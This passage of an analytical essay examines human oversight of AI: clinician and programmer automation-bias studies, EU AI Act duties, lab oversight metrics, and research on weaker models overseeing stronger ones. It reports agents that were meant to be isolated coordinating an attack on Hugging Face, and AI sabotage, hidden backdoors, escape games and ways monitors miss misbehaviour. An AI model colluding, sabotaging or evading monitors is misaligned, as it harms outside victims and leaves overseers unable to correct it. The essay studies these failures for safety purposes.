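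*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists made 5,264 assessments with help from AI. They gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI suggestion 12 times, which is 0.2% of all assessments but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong. They also corrected 477 wrong diagnoses with the AI's help.

Pathologists in this trial lost far more accuracy by rejecting correct AI suggestions than by accepting wrong ones. The AI's suggestion was right in about 98% of the assessments, while the pathologists who saw it were right in about 91%, so they must have ended up with a wrong diagnosis at least 340 times after seeing a correct suggestion. A study that measured only automation bias would not have counted these errors.

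Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some specialists received assessments from a chatbot. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell their clinical notes from those of doctors who had received no assessment, so there was no sign that they simply copied the chatbot. But this result doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

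Programmers who oversee an agent face a similar problem, because code that runs can still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who lack epistemic access often don't know it, so asking overseers whether they understand a system is a poor way to find out.

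### What raised detection

In this experiment, participants who rated themselves beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, good overseers need to be skilled in the work they oversee, and Bainbridge feared that automation would erode that skill.

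Detection also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants saw the results of their earlier work in between, which may have helped, but so may practice. Those who found a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, but some of this time went on fixing the defect.

Seeing the agent's code fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference in how often participants caught hidden defects before and after a visible failure. Still, the pattern suggests that people overseeing reliable systems may be less careful, because they may go weeks without seeing a failure.

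Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that browses the web and logs its steps. One participant used it to order a pizza and two side dishes and believed the log entry saying that all three were in the cart, although the agent had added only two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 participants found errors faster with this display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

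Explanations can also fail to protect people from an AI's errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI improved more over people working alone when the AI provided explanations, but an explanation may persuade people to accept bad advice as well as good.

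Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of doctors without these aids (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other AI models, so much of the improvement may have come from automated checking. The rating would also stay green for any error that all the models shared.

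Another approach is to give people fewer cases and more time for each. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a way to choose such cases: the system lists every answer it rates as plausible and refers the case to a person only if there is more than one. For certain tasks, people who chose from such a list were more accurate. But no person sees a case when the system is confident and wrong, so somebody still needs to check a random sample of the cases that aren't referred.

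Sterz and colleagues also suggest that overseers make up their minds before they see the AI's answer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this and still abandoned 38 correct judgments after seeing the AI's answer, so the practice reduces the problem at best. Airlines have gone further by teaching pilots how each automatic mode can fail and encouraging them to fly by hand occasionally.

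### Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The requirement was due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, it now applies from 2 August 2028.

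The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
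- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, but does not make her personally liable for failing to do it. The legal duties therefore fall mainly on the provider and deployer.

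The list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well. It includes almost nothing on fitting intentions, as Sterz and colleagues observe, although the threat of large fines gives companies a reason to follow the rules. They also find the list uneven, since a stop button is a concrete requirement but "understand" could mean almost anything. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors with 20 hours of training still followed bad advice, which suggests that awareness of automation bias is weak protection against it.

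For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If the two judged independently and each missed 60% of false matches, together they would miss 36%. But if both find the same faces confusing, or each relies on the other, the second person would catch far fewer of the errors the first one missed.

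The Act sets no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch. European standards bodies are supposed to supply technical detail, and courts will have to decide whether oversight was effective in a particular case.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green thinks rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. The promise of a human check can still help an agency justify software it should not have bought. If a tool for setting bail is biased, officials can point to the judge who has the final say, even if judges rarely notice the bias.

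The judge may also get the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a passage that The Straits Times quotes, she wrote that the human in a complex automated system may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". Sterz and colleagues' account explains why this is unfair. The landlord's employee may be blamed for the cold flat because her name is on the form, but she was not responsible for it if she had no power to change the list.

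People do sometimes catch software errors in real jobs. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied American call workers who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A fault had made their software show some wrong risk scores, and the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Sterz and colleagues cite this study and warn against abandoning oversight before anyone has worked out when it succeeds.

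Green proposes moving the main decision to the institutional level. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which, unlike an individual judge, can refuse to buy the software.

But institutional oversight can fail the same four conditions. A review board may be unable to stop a purchase, not see the test results, or consist of people who want the project to succeed. Moving oversight to a board helps if the board has more power and knowledge than the overseer it replaces, and someone should also test whether it does.

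### Counting results

A company can prove that it has human oversight by naming a reviewer, recording her clicks and filing her training certificate, but these records don't show that she has prevented any harm. Her confidence is not much better evidence, since the programmers were confident even when they missed defects.

Three measures come closer to effectiveness. The most direct is harm, which the landlord could measure by assigning some districts at random to human oversight and comparing them with the rest on how many tenants spend a week without heating. This is slow, and serious harm may be too rare to show a difference. Errors caught and correct outputs overridden are quicker to measure, but the landlord needs both, because an employee who marked every request as urgent would catch every dangerous delay but leave the plumbers unable to tell which requests to handle first.

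To count the errors she misses, the landlord has to know which requests were sorted wrongly. He can have an expert re-examine a random sample of requests, or plant errors himself. Suppose he adds 50 wrongly sorted requests to her queue and she catches 20, or 40%. With only 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 54%. If he relied instead on the software's own mistakes, and it was wrong 2% of the time, an expert would have to check about 2,500 requests to find 50 errors.

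Airports use this method. Their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage, record whether the screener notices, and alert her immediately if she misses one.

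## The oversight gap inside AI companies

The people who oversee AI agents at an AI company are harder to test than airport screeners. The people testing screeners know what a weapon looks like, but an agent's mistake may be hidden in a plausible analysis of an experiment. Companies also use the agents' work to build their next models, so an error that reviewers miss in one model may affect its successors.

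Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose ways to track whether people are keeping up. They say people oversee AI research and development (R&D) to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the results they want. The oversight gap is the amount of oversight the work needs (oversight demand) minus the amount people achieve. Oversight capacity, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, limits how much oversight people can achieve, but they may achieve less. For example, a company may employ people who could review a training run properly but assign them to other work.

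### How automation moves the gap

Automation can narrow the gap. If agents do the routine coding, researchers have more time to check results. Agents also leave logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a colleague's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which few employees would accept. The need for oversight may also fall if AI systems come to make fewer errors than people.

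Using AI agents for research can also widen the oversight gap. Agents produce more work per day, and some of it may rest on mathematics that few people can follow. A company with capable agents may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. If research speeds up, each decision may matter more, because the next model could be a bigger jump from the last.

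We can't tell from automation alone whether the oversight gap is growing, because automation can both narrow and widen it. A researcher who stops writing code has more time for review, but she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to review well. She may also spend the time making models more capable, which adds to the demand for review.

Chan and colleagues track changes in the demand for oversight rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much delay and expense a given amount of safety is worth. This is sensible, but a company can shrink its reported gap by deciding that its work needs less oversight. Two figures for the gap are therefore comparable only if the company applied the same standard both times.

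### Twice the review and a larger gap

Suppose agents at a laboratory make 1,000 code changes a week, and each change takes 30 minutes to review properly. The laboratory needs 500 hours of review a week, and its staff do 400. A year later, the agents make 3,000 changes a week, which need 1,500 hours of review, but the staff have doubled their reviewing to 800 hours.

| | Changes | Minutes needed for each | Hours needed | Hours done | Gap in hours | Share of need met |
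|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Second year, same reliability | 3,000 | 30 | 1,500 | 800 | 700 | 53% |
| Second year, better agents | 3,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Second year, much better agents | 3,000 | 15 | 750 | 800 | 0 | 100% |

If the agents are no more reliable than before, the gap grows sevenfold even though people do twice as much reviewing. If better agents cut the time needed for a proper review to 20 minutes, staff again meet 80% of the need, but the gap is still twice its original size. The gap falls below the original 100 hours only if a proper review takes less than 18 minutes.

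The calculation assumes that an hour of review is equally effective in both years. If the reviewers have lost practice and now find half as many errors per hour, their 800 hours are equivalent to only 400, and even the last row has a gap of 350 hours. The calculation also treats an hour of missing review the same whether the change corrects a spelling mistake or alters the software that monitors the agents. A company would need to weight changes by how much damage each could do.

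### Five ways to track it

Chan and colleagues list 14 metrics, five of which bear most directly on the gap.

One proposed measure is how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run, how to divide computing power between teams, and whether to release a model. The company would survey the people who made each decision, asking whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. A manager who picks from a list that an AI system drafted makes the final choice but doesn't control which options are considered. The answers would be subjective, and staff may play down the AI's role to protect their own reputations. The survey also wouldn't measure whether the decisions were good.

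Software could record researchers' time by classifying what is on their screens. This would show whether they were spending more of the day reviewing AI output and less writing code themselves. But the software can't distinguish an hour of careful reading from an hour of skimming, and it misses any thinking people do away from their desks. Employees may also object to the surveillance. As the laboratory example shows, a rise in review time means little until someone compares it with the volume of work.

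Counting defects comes closer to measuring whether human review works. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated work and record what kind of human review each item had, what defects people found, and when they found them. The timing is essential because total counts can mislead. Suppose that 2,000 reviewed changes and 2,000 unreviewed ones contain 100 defects each. Reviewers find 60, and people who later use the code find a quarter of whatever remains in each group. The totals would then be 70 defects found in the reviewed changes and 25 in the unreviewed ones, which would make the reviewed work look worse even though fewer of its defects were left for users to find.

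| | Found in review | Found in use | Total found | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed changes | 60 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Unreviewed changes | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75 |

Defects found in use are the right measure for comparing the two groups, at least if they were equally risky to begin with. The totals alone make the reviewed code look almost three times as bad. In practice, reviewers probably concentrate on the riskiest changes, which makes review look less useful than it is. Defects that nobody finds are also missing from the record. That is a bigger problem for research than for code, since people may disagree for years about whether an analysis was wrong.

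Chan and colleagues would also count subversion incidents, in which an AI system tries to undermine real work, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its own misbehaviour. It is often unclear whether the system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The count can rise because agents are behaving worse or because the company is looking harder, and it leaves out agents that evade detection.

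Another of the 14 metrics, the share of sabotage attempts that a company's safeguards catch in red-team tests, could help to interpret this one. In these tests, the company instructs an AI system to attempt sabotage in a copy of its working environment. If the safeguards catch 40% of the test attempts and staff have recorded 12 real incidents, the true number may be around 30. This estimate will be too low if real attempts are subtler than the ones the testers thought of.

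Permission lists set out which actions agents may take without human approval, such as changing the code that customers use or starting a training run. They take fairly little work to compile, because any company that runs agents has to decide on permissions anyway. But they contain only the official rules. In practice, managers may grant exceptions freely, or staff may approve requests without thinking about them. A list that permits many actions could also be reasonable if the agents were much more reliable than people.

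Most of these metrics describe automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend may appear only when there is little time left to respond. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation if they feared government intervention. Some of the data, such as permission lists, could expose security weaknesses if published. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

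### What Anthropic publishes

Outsiders can't learn from public benchmarks how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. In September 2026, the company published figures on its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

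Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

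The index mostly measures demand for oversight. By definition, a person supervises all work at AL4, but the rating doesn't indicate how closely she supervises it or how much she understands. If the same people supervised 26 times as much AI-led work in August as in February, they may have supervised each piece less well, or the work may have become easier to check.

Anthropic's monitoring figures come closer to measuring the oversight achieved. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) says Anthropic assesses its oversight of them by coverage (how much of their activity it monitors), latency (how quickly it does so) and escalation rate (how often a case goes further).

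An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before an AI agent can carry it out. In August it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

Since the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, it must process between 50 and 100 million a week. Through this process, people therefore see roughly one in every one to two million. That could be enough if the automated stages pass on the right 50. The published figures don't show whether they do, because coverage measures how often the monitor checks transcripts and the escalation rate measures how often it flags a concern, but neither measures how often it misses one.

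The published rate would be the same whether the monitor stopped most harmful decisions or only a few. Suppose all 21,000 blocked decisions were harmful. The monitor then stopped about 85% of harmful decisions if agents made 25,000 that month, but about 11% if they made 200,000.

Anthropic also estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D computing power in one week of July, and about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven R&D. The figures cover safety research as well as oversight of agents, and some of that research depends more on people's expertise than on computing power. A rise in either figure would therefore be only weak evidence that the oversight gap had narrowed.

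### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

In the same month, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks from the preceding six months that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than humans had worked. If a researcher with an average share of this agent work spent an hour a day checking it, she would have about two and a half minutes for each hour of it.

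The intervention figure suggests that people still steer long tasks. OpenAI says its agents need significant human steering to succeed, especially on complex work. But it used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and to estimate how long they would have taken a person. It excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those may be the ones that most need a human check. An intervention in a successful task also doesn't show that oversight prevented harm, since the researcher may only have supplied a missing file name.

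People also kept most of the high-level planning, which made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. Agents took over more of the technical help that colleagues used to give one another. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This saves everyone time, but experienced staff may also hear less about problems elsewhere in the company, which would reduce oversight capacity in a way that no published metric measures.

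### Who checks the figures

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times, sometimes with access to non-public material. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the report's use of a staff survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the report's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Human oversight could likewise fall behind long before any work reached AL5.

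Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from a later check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

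That assessment covered how much AI speeds up research, not how many harmful actions Anthropic's monitors miss. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. They would get access to internal systems and data comparable to what the company gives its own employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. They could then run their own red-team tests instead of relying on the company's totals. The plan would be a real improvement if the evaluators were also free to publish their results.

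### Nine days in July

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a serious failure of oversight. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had believed were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

| Date | What people knew |
|---|---|
| From May | OpenAI staff could have seen traffic between the agents, but nobody understood it |
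| 11–13 July | The attack took place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and began to contain them |

OpenAI's detection time was nine days counting from the start of the attack, four days counting from Hugging Face's disclosure, and about two months counting from May. The two-month figure seems the best measure of oversight, because people could have prevented the attack if they had understood the traffic in time. The nine-day figure better measures how long outsiders were exposed to agents whose operator didn't know what they had done.

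The victim also announced the attack before the company running the agents had linked them to it. Anthropic's monitors usually respond within seconds, but that is the time an automated system takes to judge one action. It isn't comparable to the delay in July, which lasted until people understood what many actions added up to.

A lack of staff time only partly explains the delay. Reading all 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person about 73 eight-hour days. But the agents were supposed to be isolated, so a single message between two of them would have been enough to reveal a problem, provided that someone was looking for it and knew what it meant. In Chan and colleagues' terms, OpenAI may have had the capacity to notice the problem in May without achieving oversight.

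OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release. People had been able to intervene throughout but had not known enough to do so.

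Later restrictions shifted work to other models more than they reduced it. On 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra, its most capable model at the time, into more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the company's reinforcement-learning work used 59.2% less computing power on models of Astra's class and 17.2% more on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The shift probably lowered the demand for oversight, if less capable models can do less damage, but by much less than the fall in Astra's share would suggest.

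### Can a weaker system oversee a stronger one?

One response to the gap is AI-assisted oversight, in which people use AI systems to help check other AI systems. It is hardest when the only system people trust is less capable than the one they want to check. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games between language models. They called the overseer the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini.

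The games measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues studied oversight through games between a Guard, the trusted model doing the overseeing, and a Houdini, the model trying to evade it. They gave each model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. A Guard wins half the time against a Houdini with an equal rating, and one game in 11 if its rating is 400 points lower. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the trusted model were 400 points behind in general ability.

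| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As the villagers, work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

At this difference in ability, the Guard failed about nine times in ten in three of the games. Its much better figure in Debate is hardly above chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. A player who acted at random would almost never win the other three games.

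The way these results change with ability is more encouraging. Suppose that a Guard's rating rises by m points for each point of general ability, and a Houdini's by k. If the Guard has general ability g and the Houdini is d points ahead, then the Guard's lead in the game is

(a constant for the game) + (m − k)g − kd

A wider ability gap hurts the Guard (the overseer) only as much as extra ability helps a Houdini (the system trying to evade oversight). If ability helps the Guard more than it helps a Houdini, the Guard does better when both systems improve by the same amount. This was the pattern in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Houdinis hardly played better.

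In Backdoor Code the opposite was true, and ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. But this was because more capable models were better at writing hidden faults that worked. Stronger models were no more likely to get a working fault past the Guard. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight in which ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

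These straight lines can't continue indefinitely. A model too weak to understand a game won't play better if it becomes slightly stronger, and one that already plays perfectly can't improve. Engels and colleagues found both limits in a simple counting game. A pattern among 2025 models therefore may not hold for much stronger ones.

### Oversight in steps

People could also divide a large difference in ability into smaller ones. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

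Suppose the target is 400 points ahead in general ability, each point of ability adds one point to either side's rating, and a Guard has a 400-point lead in the game over a Houdini of equal ability.

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are better than one here because each is much easier. With more than two, the extra chances to fail outweigh the gain. If Houdinis had the advantage at equal ability, a single step would be best. The success rates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so adding more would not improve them.

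Even a high success rate may not be enough if a company has to repeat the process. If each round has a chance p of failing permanently, and the rounds are a time τ apart, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

With monthly rounds and a 1% chance of failure, this is 69 months. With a 10% chance, it is less than seven. The formula assumes that p stays the same, though it might fall as people learn from earlier rounds or rise as the systems improve.

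Engels and colleagues stress that their games are simplified. The researchers told the models to deceive, but a model that learned to deceive in training might do it differently. The hidden faults in the code were often obvious to humans, while a real attack could be spread over many files. A model that plans an escape in a role-played story may also be unable to carry it out. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how often a company's monitors will fail, but they are evidence against assuming that a weaker AI system can reliably oversee a much stronger one.

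### Whether to trust the monitor

The case for AI monitors starts with the amount of work to be checked. If a person took ten seconds to check each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August, the company would need about 17,000 full-time reviewers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic can imagine companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each employee would then be responsible for the work of 100 to 1,000 people and could not personally check most of it.

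Companies also have a commercial reason to automate review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the main constraint on Anthropic's engineering. It connects this to Amdahl's law, under which the time taken by the other parts of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part. If writing code took 70% of the time and review 30%, making the writing eight times as fast would make the whole process 2.6 times as fast, and even instant writing would make it only 3.3 times as fast.

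Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes. The Next Web reports that when the company looked back at bugs that had caused incidents, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them. All of these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so the reviewer would have improved oversight, though it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

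The objection is that people who rely on a monitor have to trust it, because they can't check its work for the same reason they couldn't check the agents' work. If the monitor and the agents come from the same model, they may miss the same problems, or the monitor may notice misbehaviour like its own and not report it. Adding a second monitor to check the first raises the same problem. Engels and colleagues' method also has this weakness, because a model that has passed one check is trusted to carry out the next.

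But people can test a monitor without checking all of its work, by planting harmful actions and counting how many it catches, as airports do with images of weapons. If evaluators plant 300 and the monitor catches them all, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of actions of that kind. The test doesn't measure how well the monitor catches kinds of harm that the evaluators didn't think of. A capable system may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

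AI monitors therefore seem most likely to narrow the gap for harms that people can describe in advance and recognise in a single action. The evidence is weaker for harms that emerge from the combined actions of many agents, none of which does anything unusual alone. Anthropic's system for examining records afterwards is meant to catch these as well, but the company hasn't published how often it succeeds.

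Companies could also hold down the demand for oversight until their capacity catches up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. He proposed basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's loss figures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

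Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, including much of its skill at writing code, so two models with the same loss could need very different amounts of oversight. The milestones also need a measure, and a reasonable start would be the share of planted sabotage attempts that a company's monitors catch, especially if outside evaluators designed the attempts and the company didn't know when to expect them.

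## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because institutions would stop needing them, even if no AI system rebelled or suddenly became much more capable. Even if a company caught every act of sabotage by its AI agents, people outside it could still lose influence because of what the agents do well.

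Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need them to carry out the work. If a city housing office adopts a harsh eviction rule, it needs clerks to apply it, and some will delay cases, warn tenants or talk to a newspaper. Software would apply the rule to everyone on the same day. The tenants could still vote, but they would lose the informal protection the clerks had given them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this kind of influence because every society so far has had it.

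Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because they depend on human labour and cooperation.
2. AI can replace much of that labour and cooperation.
3. Competition rewards organisations that make the replacement.
4. When people lose influence over one of these systems, they become less able to correct the others.
5. The loss may become irreversible.

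Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. Doubts about the last premise matter less than they seem to, because losing influence for 50 years would be bad enough.

### Institutions that failed the people they needed

Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers and treated them atrociously, so an institution that needs people won't necessarily serve them. Modern democracies may not serve most people very well either, if average Americans get the policies they want mainly when affluent people want them too. Critics can therefore say that people have less influence to lose to AI than those who warn of its gradual loss assume.

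Kulveit and colleagues' premise requires only that people can withhold something from institutions that depend on them, even if those institutions are unjust. In August 1980, Poland had no free elections, but its government needed the work of the strikers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk and agreed to let them form an independent trade union. Their leverage had limits, and the government imposed martial law the following year. But if the shipyards had been able to run without workers, the government would have had little reason to negotiate.

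The dispute is over how much of people's influence comes from being needed and how much from laws, elections and moral beliefs. States that live on oil revenue offer a rough test, because they depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies share their oil wealth generously with citizens but give them little say in government. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive without much of the dependence on citizens that may have helped create them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed anyone.

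### Living off property

People might keep their influence after AI takes over most jobs, because the rights to vote and own property don't depend on being useful. Pensioners, for example, keep both rights after they stop working. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, makes the economic part of this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and the discussion that followed it. He expects that people could have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money today.

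The reply is that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. A plumber who loses his savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing to fall back on. Pensioners are a reassuring example partly because nearly everyone expects to become one, and because younger relatives who work and vote want them looked after. If nobody's work were needed, pensioners would have no such allies. Many people also own little or nothing, so they would depend on taxes and on whoever decided how to spend them.

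Formal rights can outlast real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how much it collects or how the government spends the money. English kings lost this power through open conflict. Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, and James II fled the country. The monarchy is therefore poor evidence that people lose influence gradually and without resisting.

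### Whom the AI serves

A company that waits for its managers to discuss every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Davidson doesn't dispute this pressure, but he questions whether delegating is a loss, because people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. AI systems that shared their goals might handle difficult problems better and so increase people's effective control. People would then be in a similar position to Ashby's general, who only has to name the hill he wants. In that case, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

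Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend either on AI systems with the wrong goals or on a few people gaining power over everyone else. He guesses, without giving a calculation, that a catastrophe involving neither is about a tenth as likely as one caused by misaligned AI or extreme concentration of power.

Making an AI system faithful to its user doesn't settle who the user is. If a ministry's AI obeys the president personally, he gains the kind of power over soldiers and officials that Davidson warns about. If it obeys the ministry as an organisation, it may win larger budgets and more court cases for the ministry while the minister signs papers she has no time to read. Davidson asks why officials in that position wouldn't foresee the problem and change the AI's goals.

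Competition could lead companies to hand their decisions to AI even if this leaves them all worse off. Suppose that whenever one of ten companies delegates, it gains 3, but all ten, itself included, lose 1. Each company is better off by 2 if it delegates, whatever the others do. But if all ten delegate, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending up 7 worse off. An honest AI adviser could explain this to all ten managers without changing any company's incentive. The companies would need an enforceable agreement. Good advisers might help them negotiate one, but the managers would still have to settle who gives up what.

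Alignment with users therefore makes this premise less worrying for decisions that mainly affect the user. It helps much less when a decision benefits one user but harms everyone else, as when the assistants pushed boxes into a bystander's way.

### Would people notice and resist?

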